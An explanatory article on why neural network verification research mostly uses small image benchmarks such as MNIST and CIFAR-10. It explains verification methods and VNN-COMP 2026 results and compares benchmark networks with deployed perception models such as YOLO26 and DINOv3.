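# Why Neural Network Verification Stays with Small Image Benchmarks, and How Far It Is from Production Perception Models

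## What it means to verify a neural network

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it behaves as specified on every input in a given set. The field grew out of formal verification, which proves that software and hardware meet a written specification, and it took off around 2017, when tools could first handle networks of a few hundred neurons. Much of the demand comes from builders of cars, aircraft and robots. Their machines depend on perception models, networks that turn camera or other sensor data into labels, boxes, masks or positions, and a perception mistake can kill someone. But most published proofs cover small classifiers that sort tiny images into a modest number of categories. The basic definitions and an example small enough to work by hand already show some of the reasons for this mismatch.

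Each neuron in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The usual activation function in verification research is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to a single linear function and would be easy to verify. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) attribute the difficulty of verification to these functions.

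### Testing, attacking and proving

People usually judge a network by running it on images it did not train on and counting the errors, which shows how it performs on those images. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

An attack is a test that actively searches for an input on which the network fails. Changes too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted class of an image, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The standard way to look for one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's gradients to change the pixels in the direction that most increases the error, then pulls the result back into the permitted range after each step. If the attack succeeds, it proves that the network can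 fail within that range. If it doesn't, a better attack might still succeed. A proof rules out that possibility because it covers every input in the range.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports test accuracy, accuracy under attack and verified accuracy for the same networks. One small classifier of handwritten digits labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly. When PGD could shift each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network still labelled 95.89% correctly. The verifier proved that 95.62% would be labelled correctly under any such shift, and it found an input that the network gets wrong for each of the remaining images. The two figures differ by only 0.27 percentage points. For a network of the same design, trained and tested with shifts of up to 0.4, the three figures were 73.87%, 60.78% and 51.02%,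 so the attack missed counterexamples for nearly one test image in ten. A stronger attack would probably have found some of them, but it would not have shown how many were left.

### What there is to prove

A proof needs an exact statement. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write the general form of this statement as "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P picks out the inputs under consideration, and Q is what must hold of the output. P and Q together form the specification.

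For some networks, engineers can define P and Q from what they know about the task. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and recommend a turn or no turn. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft. This property is clearly desirable, and its condition on the intruder translates directly into intervals on the five inputs.

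Nobody can do the same for "this picture contains a pedestrian". Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, makes the point with digits: a formula that separates a 2 from a 7 in all common handwriting styles is so hard to write that people train a network instead. So image verification falls back on examples. Take one image x₀ that the network labels correctly as class c, and require that the label survive every small change. This is local robustness:

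for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and every class j other than c: f_c(x) > f_j(x)

where f_c(x) is the score of class c. The number ε is the perturbation radius, and the double bars are a norm, a way of measuring how big a change is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every one of the 784 pixels of a digit image moves by 0.1, the change measures 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2. If only one pixel moves by 0.1, it measures 0.1 in both. Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable. Most work discussed here uses ℓ∞, and since colour values usually run from 0 to 255, papers write the radius as a fraction: 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps.

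The choice of ε matters. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible radius reveals little about real robustness, while a large one includes images that have changed enough to need a different label. The property is also local, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not apply to a second photograph of the same sign taken a metre to the left. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually receive, but in most cases that set has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the images in a dataset.

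Those datasets are few, and they differ above all in size.

| Dataset | Image | Numbers per input | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10, 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 |
| ImageNet, at the usual size | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

A colour image has three input values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each value is one dimension of the region that a proof must cover. Under ℓ∞ that region is a box, and a box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 corners, a number with 237 digits. Checking every corner is infeasible and would not be enough, because a counterexample can lie inside the box.

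### Proven, violated, unknown

In VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, each problem is called an instance and consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists the answers a tool can give. "Proven" means the property holds for every input in the specified set. A tool that answers "violated" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. Any other result, including "unknown", a timeout or a crash, scores no points.

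A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. SobolBox, an entrant in 2026, is not sound. It samples inputs, searches onward from the most promising ones, and reports "proven" if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Most other verifiers are designed to be sound but compromise on completeness. Completeness assumes unlimited time, and Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one.

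The summary figure for a whole test set is certified accuracy: the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated radius. It is a floor under the true value. Attacks supply a ceiling, and the unknowns lie in between. For another of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues examined, with only 500 ReLUs, proofs covered 69.19% of the images and counterexamples 14.36%. The solver ran out of time on the rest, about a sixth of the test set. (Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input, yields a different, statistical sort of certificate.)

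### One proof by hand

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first minus the second:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The property to prove is f ≤ 0.25, which is true because f is always zero. A verifier that handles the neurons separately cannot detect that they are identical. The example is deliberately trivial, but real networks contain many neurons that depend on the same inputs in less obvious ways.

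Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value from layer to layer. Each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, and the bounds on f are [−1, 1]. These bounds are correct but useless, since 1 is more than 0.25. In fact, f cannot reach 1, because the first neuron outputs 1 only when x = 1 and the second outputs 0 only when x ≤ 0. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track how both neurons depend on the same input. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents a method meant to reduce this error.

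A better method keeps each neuron's output tied to its input, but loosely. Suppose a ReLU has input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Ehlers replaces the bent line y = max(0, z) with three straight constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together these bounds enclose a triangle that contains the bent line. Replacing a function with simpler bounds that contain it is called relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 1, the roof of the triangle is (x + 1)/2. f is now largest when the first neuron is on the roof and the second is on the floor, which gives (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x). This is 0 at both ends of the range and peaks at 0.5 when x = 0. By symmetry, the minimum is −0.5. The relaxation therefore gives [−0.5, 0.5], which is half as wide as before but still not tight enough. Both extremes occur at x = 0, which makes it a possible counterexample, but the real network outputs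 0 there, so it is not one. The result at this stage is "unknown".

All the looseness comes from unstable neurons, whose input can be either positive or negative. If the input cannot be negative, the ReLU outputs it unchanged, and if it cannot be positive, the ReLU outputs zero. A linear formula is exact in both cases, so no relaxation is needed.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. For x ≥ 0, both neurons output x, so f = x − x = 0. For x ≤ 0, both output 0, so f = 0. The bounds are now exactly 0 in both cases, which proves the property.

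How much a split helps depends on the method used to compute the bounds. On the right half alone, interval arithmetic still places both neurons between 0 and 1 and returns [−1, 1]. Bringing every bound down to 0.25 would require cutting that half into four pieces. In this example, a single split also happens to stabilise both neurons. In general, n unstable neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states to consider, and the problem is NP-complete.

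Branch and bound is the process of computing bounds, splitting the cases they cannot settle, and bounding the parts again. Bunel and colleagues set out the general procedure. The verifier first rewrites the property so that it holds exactly when some output stays positive. For robustness, that output is the smallest lead of the correct class over any other. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled cases, takes one, splits it, and computes a lower bound for each part. It removes parts with a positive bound from the list. The search ends with a counterexample if a concrete input gives a negative value, or with a proof if the list becomes empty. A split can halve the range of an input or fix the sign of a neuron's input. In the toy network, these are the same thing. In Bunel and colleagues' experiments, halving inputs worked well on small problems with few inputs, but it is often inadequate for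 large networks, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on neurons.

### The families of verifiers

The first family uses a general-purpose solver or a modified one. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic to search for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear problems. It keeps a trial value for every quantity in the network, allows some ReLUs to have inconsistent values temporarily, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after it has needed repair five times. Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). In the toy example, the constraints on a neuron's output y include y ≤ x + 1 − a and y ≤ a. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the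 two gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2, the upper edge of the triangle. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the same relaxation and becomes exact by branching on a.

Bound propagation with branch and bound uses formulas alone instead of a solver. Its best-known method, CROWN, keeps the upper edge of the triangle but replaces the two-part lower edge with a single line αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. It then substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input, which gives a linear function of the image whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. On the toy network this yields f ≤ 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than intervals, while α = 1/2 gives 0.5, as good as the full triangle. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradients to search for good slopes. Bound propagation used to handle splits poorly. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021)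 illustrates this with two inputs x and y between −1 and 1. Plain propagation can bound x + y by −2 and 2, but cannot use the constraint x − y ≥ 0 obtained by splitting another neuron. Beta-CROWN includes such constraints through extra multipliers, β, which it tunes along with the slopes. SuperSimple, which Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 entrants, is a minimal example of this family. It attacks with PGD, tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if all three fail, so it is incomplete because it never splits.

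Set-based reachability, the third family, pushes a geometric shape through the network layer by layer and checks whether the resulting shape touches the forbidden region. The tools CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are boxes that have been stretched, sheared and projected. With a zonotope, each toy neuron becomes x/2 + 1/4 plus an error of at most 1/4 either way. The subtraction cancels the x/2 terms but leaves the errors, so the result is again [−0.5, 0.5]. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which include explicit linear constraints. Star sets can represent the reachable outputs of a ReLU network exactly, but this requires splitting the set in two wherever it straddles the bend of a ReLU.

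The families overlap. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, Ehlers's SMT-style solver, are both special cases of branch and bound. CORA also splits inputs and neurons, and α,β-CROWN, the main bound-propagation tool, falls back on mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

### From ACAS Xu to GPUs

Ehlers cites a method from 2010 that was tested on networks of 6 nodes, and work from 2015 that had difficulty with 26. Reluplex extended verification to networks with 300 ReLUs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 ACAS Xu networks of that size, each with five inputs, which engineers were considering as a replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. In roughly four and a half days of computing, they proved one property, about the scores when the intruder is distant and slow, for 41 networks, and the check timed out on the other four. Another property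 was false for 35 networks, but their behaviour was judged acceptable on closer study. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which the property was too strict to allow.

Later the same year, Tjeng and colleagues published a mixed-integer method that was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on MNIST. Their largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier, had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver hit its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, that network classifies just 27% of the test images correctly. They also found that proof time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number. One MNIST network had 48,064 ReLUs, but only about 312 were unstable on a typical image. Two other networks had the same 4,804-ReLU design and differed only in training. The one with 121 unstable ReLUs per image took 3.5 seconds on average, while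 the one with 546 took 136 seconds.

Verification next moved to graphics processors (GPUs). Branch and bound had relied on linear programming solvers, which run poorly on GPUs, whereas bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs are built for. *Fast and Complete* (Xu et al., 2020) used bound propagation to bound many cases in parallel. Beta-CROWN then added a way to handle splits, which bound propagation had lacked. Wang and colleagues report that it verified a common set of CIFAR-10 problems up to three orders of magnitude faster than linear programming. The verifier built on it, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2021 and again in 2026.

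## How large the gap is

VNN-COMP 2026, the competition that α,β-CROWN won, is the broadest single record of what verifier developers attempt. Ladner and colleagues count 553 networks and 3,618 instances in it. Most of these networks are smaller than the perception models that companies release, but how much smaller depends heavily on the measure. Some detectors in everyday use have fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the competition's image classifiers, while one large vision model has about 100,000 times as many as the competition's smallest vision transformer.

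### What the competition contains

The entries closest to perception are image classifiers. Three are residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry values past some layers. Two of these classify CIFAR-100 images and have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and the third classifies TinyImageNet images and has 3.6 million. Three other networks classify traffic signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of which can only be +1 or −1. The best of them labels 96.45% of German road signs correctly in 64 × 64 pixel images.

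The two vision transformers are much smaller, at 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using all the others, a step called attention. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The networks have two and three layers and correctly label only about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images.

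Of the 25 benchmarks in the organisers' overview, only two have more inputs than a 64 × 64 colour image. One is VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and classifies ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University entered it to scale up the networks under analysis. The other, from Collins Aerospace, has only 1.8 million parameters but about 1.2 million inputs, which is consistent with a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. It contributes six instances.

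Some entries in that overview may be unreliable. Its row for a YOLO object detector nearly repeats the row for NN4Sys, a set of database and video-streaming networks with up to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. According to the YOLO benchmark's description, the detector takes a 52 × 52 colour image, which is 8,112 numbers, and has a much smaller backbone than the original YOLOv2. The overview lists 9,408 inputs for TinyImageNet, but that benchmark's description lists 12,288. The lower figure equals 56 × 56 × 3, so the network may use cropped images. The organisers' tables are also inconsistent about whether VGG-16 and the vision transformers belong to the regular track or the extended track. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

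### What research papers test on

Research papers mostly use smaller benchmarks than even the CIFAR-100 networks. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) collects 79 image classifiers from earlier verification work to compare eight verifiers. Of these classifiers, 41 are for MNIST digits and 38 are for CIFAR-10 pictures. The collection is not a random sample of the field, because it covers only local robustness under ℓ∞ and draws on public repositories. But it does reflect what a developer with a new verifier is likely to download. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), notes that local robustness benchmarks are most often classifiers for one of these two datasets.

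The competition used to look much the same. Its image classifiers in 2021 were 11 CIFAR and 7 MNIST networks, according to König, Bosman and colleagues in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, an earlier workshop version of the study. For the following year, König counts 13 CIFAR networks, only 2 for MNIST, and 2 for TinyImageNet or ImageNet.

Newer papers still use small image benchmarks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) tests a new search order on 690 problems from five networks, two for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on how much each input contributes to a prediction. Its image datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing in the MNIST format), CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs scaled to CIFAR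 size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists CIFAR-10, MNIST, the same traffic signs and an aircraft taxiing task as standard benchmarks.

Verification research has come to treat small networks as large. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), for example, checks a driving safety property on two convolutional networks with six layers each, and presents them as an example of the larger networks typical of real-world applications.

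In their early survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) named AlexNet and GoogLeNet as too large for general-purpose reasoning tools. They also complained that most papers used their own case studies, with MNIST the one exception, and asked for a shared library of benchmarks. VNN-COMP now provides that library, which includes VGG-16, a network with more parameters than either AlexNet or GoogLeNet. The datasets used in ordinary papers have changed far less.

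### The models in use

A real-time object detector draws a labelled box around each object in an image, fast enough for video. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a detector in five sizes, which takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 GPU. They call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for Ultralytics, the company that makes it, but YOLO models do export to phones, embedded boards and cloud servers. YOLO26 also has a segmentation version, which outlines the shape of each object. The largest segmentation model has 62.73 million parameters, according to *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026), which compares models on orchard images at 640 × 640 and 960 × 960 pixels. Even at the lower resolution, each image has 1,228,800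 input numbers, three per pixel.

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more objects, names them correctly and places the boxes more tightly. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the YOLO26 detectors score between 40.9 and 57.5. Transformer-based detectors can be larger. The biggest RF-DETR model has 126.9 million parameters and scores 59.9 in *YOLO26* (2026), a separate paper that takes its figures from a public leaderboard.

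Many perception systems start from a backbone, a general network that turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers describing its parts. Smaller networks then use these features for particular tasks. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a backbone with 7 billion parameters at Meta. A detector built on it, with the backbone's parameters frozen, scored 66.1 on COCO. They also show the backbone's features for an image of 4096 × 4096 pixels, or about 50 million input numbers. Few robots could run a model that size, and Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller networks to imitate it. *UltraBench 2* (2026), an evaluation on ultrasound images, lists 86 million parameters for the ViT-Base version and 307 million for ViT-Large.

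For driving, *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models* (2025) uses backbones of this type in models that turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. The backbones are from the previous generation, DINOv2, and have 21 million to 300 million parameters. The models are research prototypes, and the networks in production cars may be larger or smaller.

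| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Architecture | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VNN-COMP 2026* | | | | | |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | transformer | 10 classes | 60–62% |
| Traffic sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | convolutional, binary weights | 43 classes | 82–96% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | convolutional | 100 classes | – |
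| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 or 12,288 | convolutional | 200 classes | – |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | convolutional | 1,000 classes | – |
| *Models in use* | | | | | |
| YOLO26, largest segmentation version | 62.7 million | 1,228,800 | mostly convolutional | boxes, labels and outlines | up to 57.5 mAP (detection version) |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | transformer | features | depends on the task |
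| DINOv3, full size | 7 billion | up to about 50 million | transformer | features | 66.1 mAP with a detector on top |

(A dash means that the competition report gives no accuracy.)

The YOLO26 model has 17 times as many parameters and 400 times as many inputs as the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet. ViT-Base has 23 times as many parameters and 49 times as many inputs as that ResNet, and DINOv3 has about 1,800 times as many parameters. ViT-Base is also more than 1,100 times the size of either transformer in the competition.

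Most of these ratios are much smaller if the verification network is VGG-16. It has more than twice as many parameters as the YOLO26 model, and it has more parameters than ViT-Base with the same number of inputs. YOLO26 still has eight times as many inputs as VGG-16, and DINOv3 has 51 times as many parameters. YOLO11n, the smallest detector of the previous generation, has only 2.6 million parameters according to Jocher and colleagues, fewer than the larger CIFAR-100 network. Whether verifiers are limited to networks a thousand times smaller than real ones therefore depends on which networks are compared and how size is measured.

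### Parameters are a poor yardstick

A verifier has to deal with neurons, and their number can be far out of proportion to the number of parameters. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each with 27 weights (3 × 3 pixels in three colours) and a bias, for a total of 64 × 28 = 1,792 parameters. But the layer applies every filter at all 224 × 224 positions, so it contains 3,211,264 ReLUs. A much later layer, which connects 25,088 values to 4,096 neurons, has about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters but only 4,096 ReLUs.

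VGG-16 has roughly 13.6 million ReLUs, about 2,000 times as many as the largest network that Zhang and colleagues test, which has 6,756. The number of neurons also grows with image resolution. Going from 640 × 640 to 960 × 960 pixels adds no parameters to a convolutional network, because it reuses its filters, but it gives the convolutional layers 2.25 times as many neurons.

Even the number of neurons gives only an upper limit on how hard a network is to verify. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the difficulty mainly to activations that behave non-linearly, which agrees with Tjeng and colleagues' finding about unstable ReLUs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built a competition benchmark around this effect. Their tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes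 the same property harder to prove.

This count does not suit transformers very well, because attention multiplies computed values together and applies a normalising function called softmax. The number of patches is a more informative measure. The competition's vision transformers divide a 32 × 32 image into 4 or 16 patches. ViT-Base usually uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so it divides a 224 × 224 image into 196. In each layer, attention relates every patch to itself and to every other patch, which gives 16 or 256 pairs in the competition networks and 38,416 in ViT-Base.

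The parameter count of a verified network does not indicate how many of its inputs were allowed to vary. The largest networks in the competition include image generators with up to 68 million parameters, each joined to a second network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in the generated picture. The combined network has only five inputs, one for the requested distance and four for the surroundings. Networks in another benchmark have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. With so few inputs, splitting the input ranges is practical. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and some of its instances allow only one pixel to change, which means at most three inputs, while others allow all 150,528 inputs to change.

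König uses radii from 0.004 to 0.04, or about one to ten steps on the 255-step colour scale. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a CIFAR-10 network from the competition and sets the radius to 0.001 because the network is not very robust. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of one step, and an ordinary 8-bit camera cannot store any other picture within that distance of the original. A proof at this radius can still be useful for research on verifiers, but it is of little use to a camera's owner.

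MetaRoom, an indoor robotics benchmark, also uses very small perturbations. It moves the camera, which is far more realistic than changing pixels independently, but only by about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

A fixed radius also allows a larger overall perturbation as images grow. Under ℓ∞, the distance from the centre of the box to a corner is ε√n, where n is the number of inputs. Going from CIFAR to a 640 × 640 image multiplies n by 400 and this distance by 20, although the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

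Finally, a classifier's output is easy to check. For robustness on CIFAR-10, the correct class must score higher than nine others, and on ImageNet it must score higher than 999. The competition's small YOLO network outputs 125 × 13 × 13 = 21,125 numbers, but the property to be checked requires only that at least one box still detects the right object. A system that labels every pixel of a 640 × 640 image makes 409,600 decisions, some of which matter much more than others. The output of a backbone such as DINOv3 is even harder to check, because it consists of features and there is no agreed rule for which features are wrong.

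The competition allows 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 instance, which is one proof about one image. In that time, the slowest YOLO26 detector could process about 8,500 images.

### What the counts leave open

An inventory can show that the gap exists, but not why. A large network may be absent from a benchmark because no verifier can handle it, or because nobody submitted it. The competition's rules also encourage moderately sized networks, since all the instances in a benchmark together may take at most six hours. The CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps only the two medium-sized networks of the four its proposers used in 2022, to reduce its complexity.

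It is just as hard to tell why individual papers choose the network sizes they do. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) bases its sizes partly on earlier papers and partly on what verifiers can handle, and describes its largest networks as very close to the tools' limits. Custom and technical limits both favor these sizes, so the sizes alone don't show how much each mattered. Size also isn't always what makes a network hard to verify, since Tjeng and colleagues' two MNIST networks differ in difficulty despite having the same design.

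Five explanations are plausible, and they do not exclude one another:

1. Exact search is hard. In the worst case a complete verifier may need exponential time, and faster computers would then extend its reach only slightly.
2. Fast bounds are loose. The errors of relaxation can build up from layer to layer. Tighter bounds at an affordable cost would help.
3. Ordinary training yields networks that are hard to verify. If so, the same architecture should become much easier after training that aims at provability, and what matters is how much accuracy this costs.
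4. Perception tasks lack specifications. No amount of computing power can prove a property that nobody has managed to write down.
5. Research habits favour small benchmarks. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are cheap, familiar and easy to compare with earlier papers. To the extent that habit is the cause, existing verifiers should already work on larger networks that few people have tried.

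## What verifiers solve in competition

Running existing tools on larger networks would help show whether habit alone keeps verification on small images. VNN-COMP comes closest to such a trial, because the organisers run every tool themselves, on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, a network of 138 million parameters. It also failed on more than a third of the problems about two vision transformers that are roughly 1,800 times smaller, so the number of parameters does not explain the difference.

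### The rules

Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks and set the time limit for each instance. Ladner and colleagues cap the sum of those limits at six hours per benchmark, which allows six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes. The *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021) has the same cap. Two benchmarks exceed it in the organisers' 2026 table, one on power grids with 11.5 hours and one on aircraft taxiing with 15. Six hours spread over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would leave about two seconds per image. So the competition samples at most a few hundred instances from an image dataset and does not measure certified accuracy.

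The organisers rent the machines from Amazon Web Services. Each team picks either a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, or a smaller one with a single GPU that has 16 or 24 GB of memory. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on the 24 GB card. These machines are modest by the standards of companies that train perception models, partly because of cost. The time limits of all benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so 13 tools that entered everything and always ran to the limit would occupy machines for about 1,900 hours. Ladner and colleagues give the high cost of running all submissions as one reason for publishing their evaluation platform, which lets teams test on their own machines.

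A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that guesses "proven" therefore gains points on average only if its probability of being wrong is below 1/16. But nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false "proven" earns the full 10 points. The penalty therefore deters guessing "proven" only on benchmarks where counterexamples exist and some tool can find them.

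The organisers then convert each tool's points on a benchmark to a percentage of the best tool's points, so that every benchmark counts equally, whether it has 18 instances, like VGG-16, or 1,080, like safeNLP. Otherwise the result would depend heavily on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers that supplies almost a third of the regular track's 3,373 instances.

Since 2024, tool authors have voted on which benchmarks enter the regular track. Even if they favor benchmarks their own tools can handle, the vote has excluded none, because a single vote is enough to place a benchmark in the extended track and every benchmark received at least one in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026, the regular track grew to 24 and the extended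 track shrank to 6.

### Image classifiers in 2026

The table gives results for four image benchmarks and, for contrast, one non-image benchmark. Its last column shows the share of instances that the best tool solved, by proof or by counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proven | Violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
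| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 or 12,288 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 89.0% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 100% |

(The transformer row leaves out one tool, ACT, whose perfect score is doubtful for reasons given below.)

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. To remove easy instances, it discarded every image that plain CROWN, the basic bound-propagation method, could already prove robust. It kept a small proportion of images with known adversarial examples, around 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to help catch tools that wrongly claim proofs. Each instance has a 100-second time limit.

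α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, or 63.5%, but because of this filter, that percentage is not a certified accuracy. Restoring the images that CROWN proves immediately would raise it, while restoring those that the network mislabels or that an attack can break would lower it. The results also do not show that TinyImageNet is easier than CIFAR-100, because the instances come from different networks and were filtered separately, and the competition report gives no radius for either set.

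The results of SuperSimple, the minimal tool that attacks and bounds but never splits, show the effect of the filter. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner, but proved nothing. On TinyImageNet it found 35 and again proved nothing. It ran without a GPU, so some of these failures may be due to time, but one would expect such results from a benchmark that excludes instances simple bounds can settle. Proofs on the remaining instances depend on more complex methods, and the tools differ widely in how well they use them. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University that borrows its search from logic solvers, solved 68.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances, while PyRAT solved 59.5% and ACT 24.5%.

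Of the 200 TinyImageNet instances, 22 were not solved by any tool. The two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and a newcomer called Vibecheck, were written separately but proved exactly the same 139 instances, and their results differ by a single counterexample. Vibecheck completed almost all of its proofs in under 40 seconds, with 60 seconds still left, so a slightly faster GPU would probably not have settled the unsolved instances.

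Verifiers can leave instances unsolved even when the networks are small. One benchmark, from the developers of the CORA verifier, uses fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with at most 1.1 million parameters and about 30 seconds per instance. The best tools solved 152 of its 180 instances (84.4%), finding 127 counterexamples but only 25 proofs.

### What the VGG-16 proofs cover

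Of the competition's benchmarks, VGG-16 departs most from the usual view of verification. Stanley Bak, who proposed it, randomly chose both the images and the pixels that may change, which range from a single pixel to the whole image depending on the instance.

The running times split the 18 instances into two groups. α,β-CROWN needed between 9 and 26 seconds for each of the first 15, and 1,102, 1,051 and 1,103 seconds for the last three. The 18 instances share six hours, so the average limit is 20 minutes, and those three finished close to it. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved only the 15 quick instances, in about a minute or less each. Vibecheck proved these and one of the slow ones. Ladner and colleagues do not say how many pixels vary in each instance, but the simplest explanation for the jump in running time is that the slow instances vary far more of the image.

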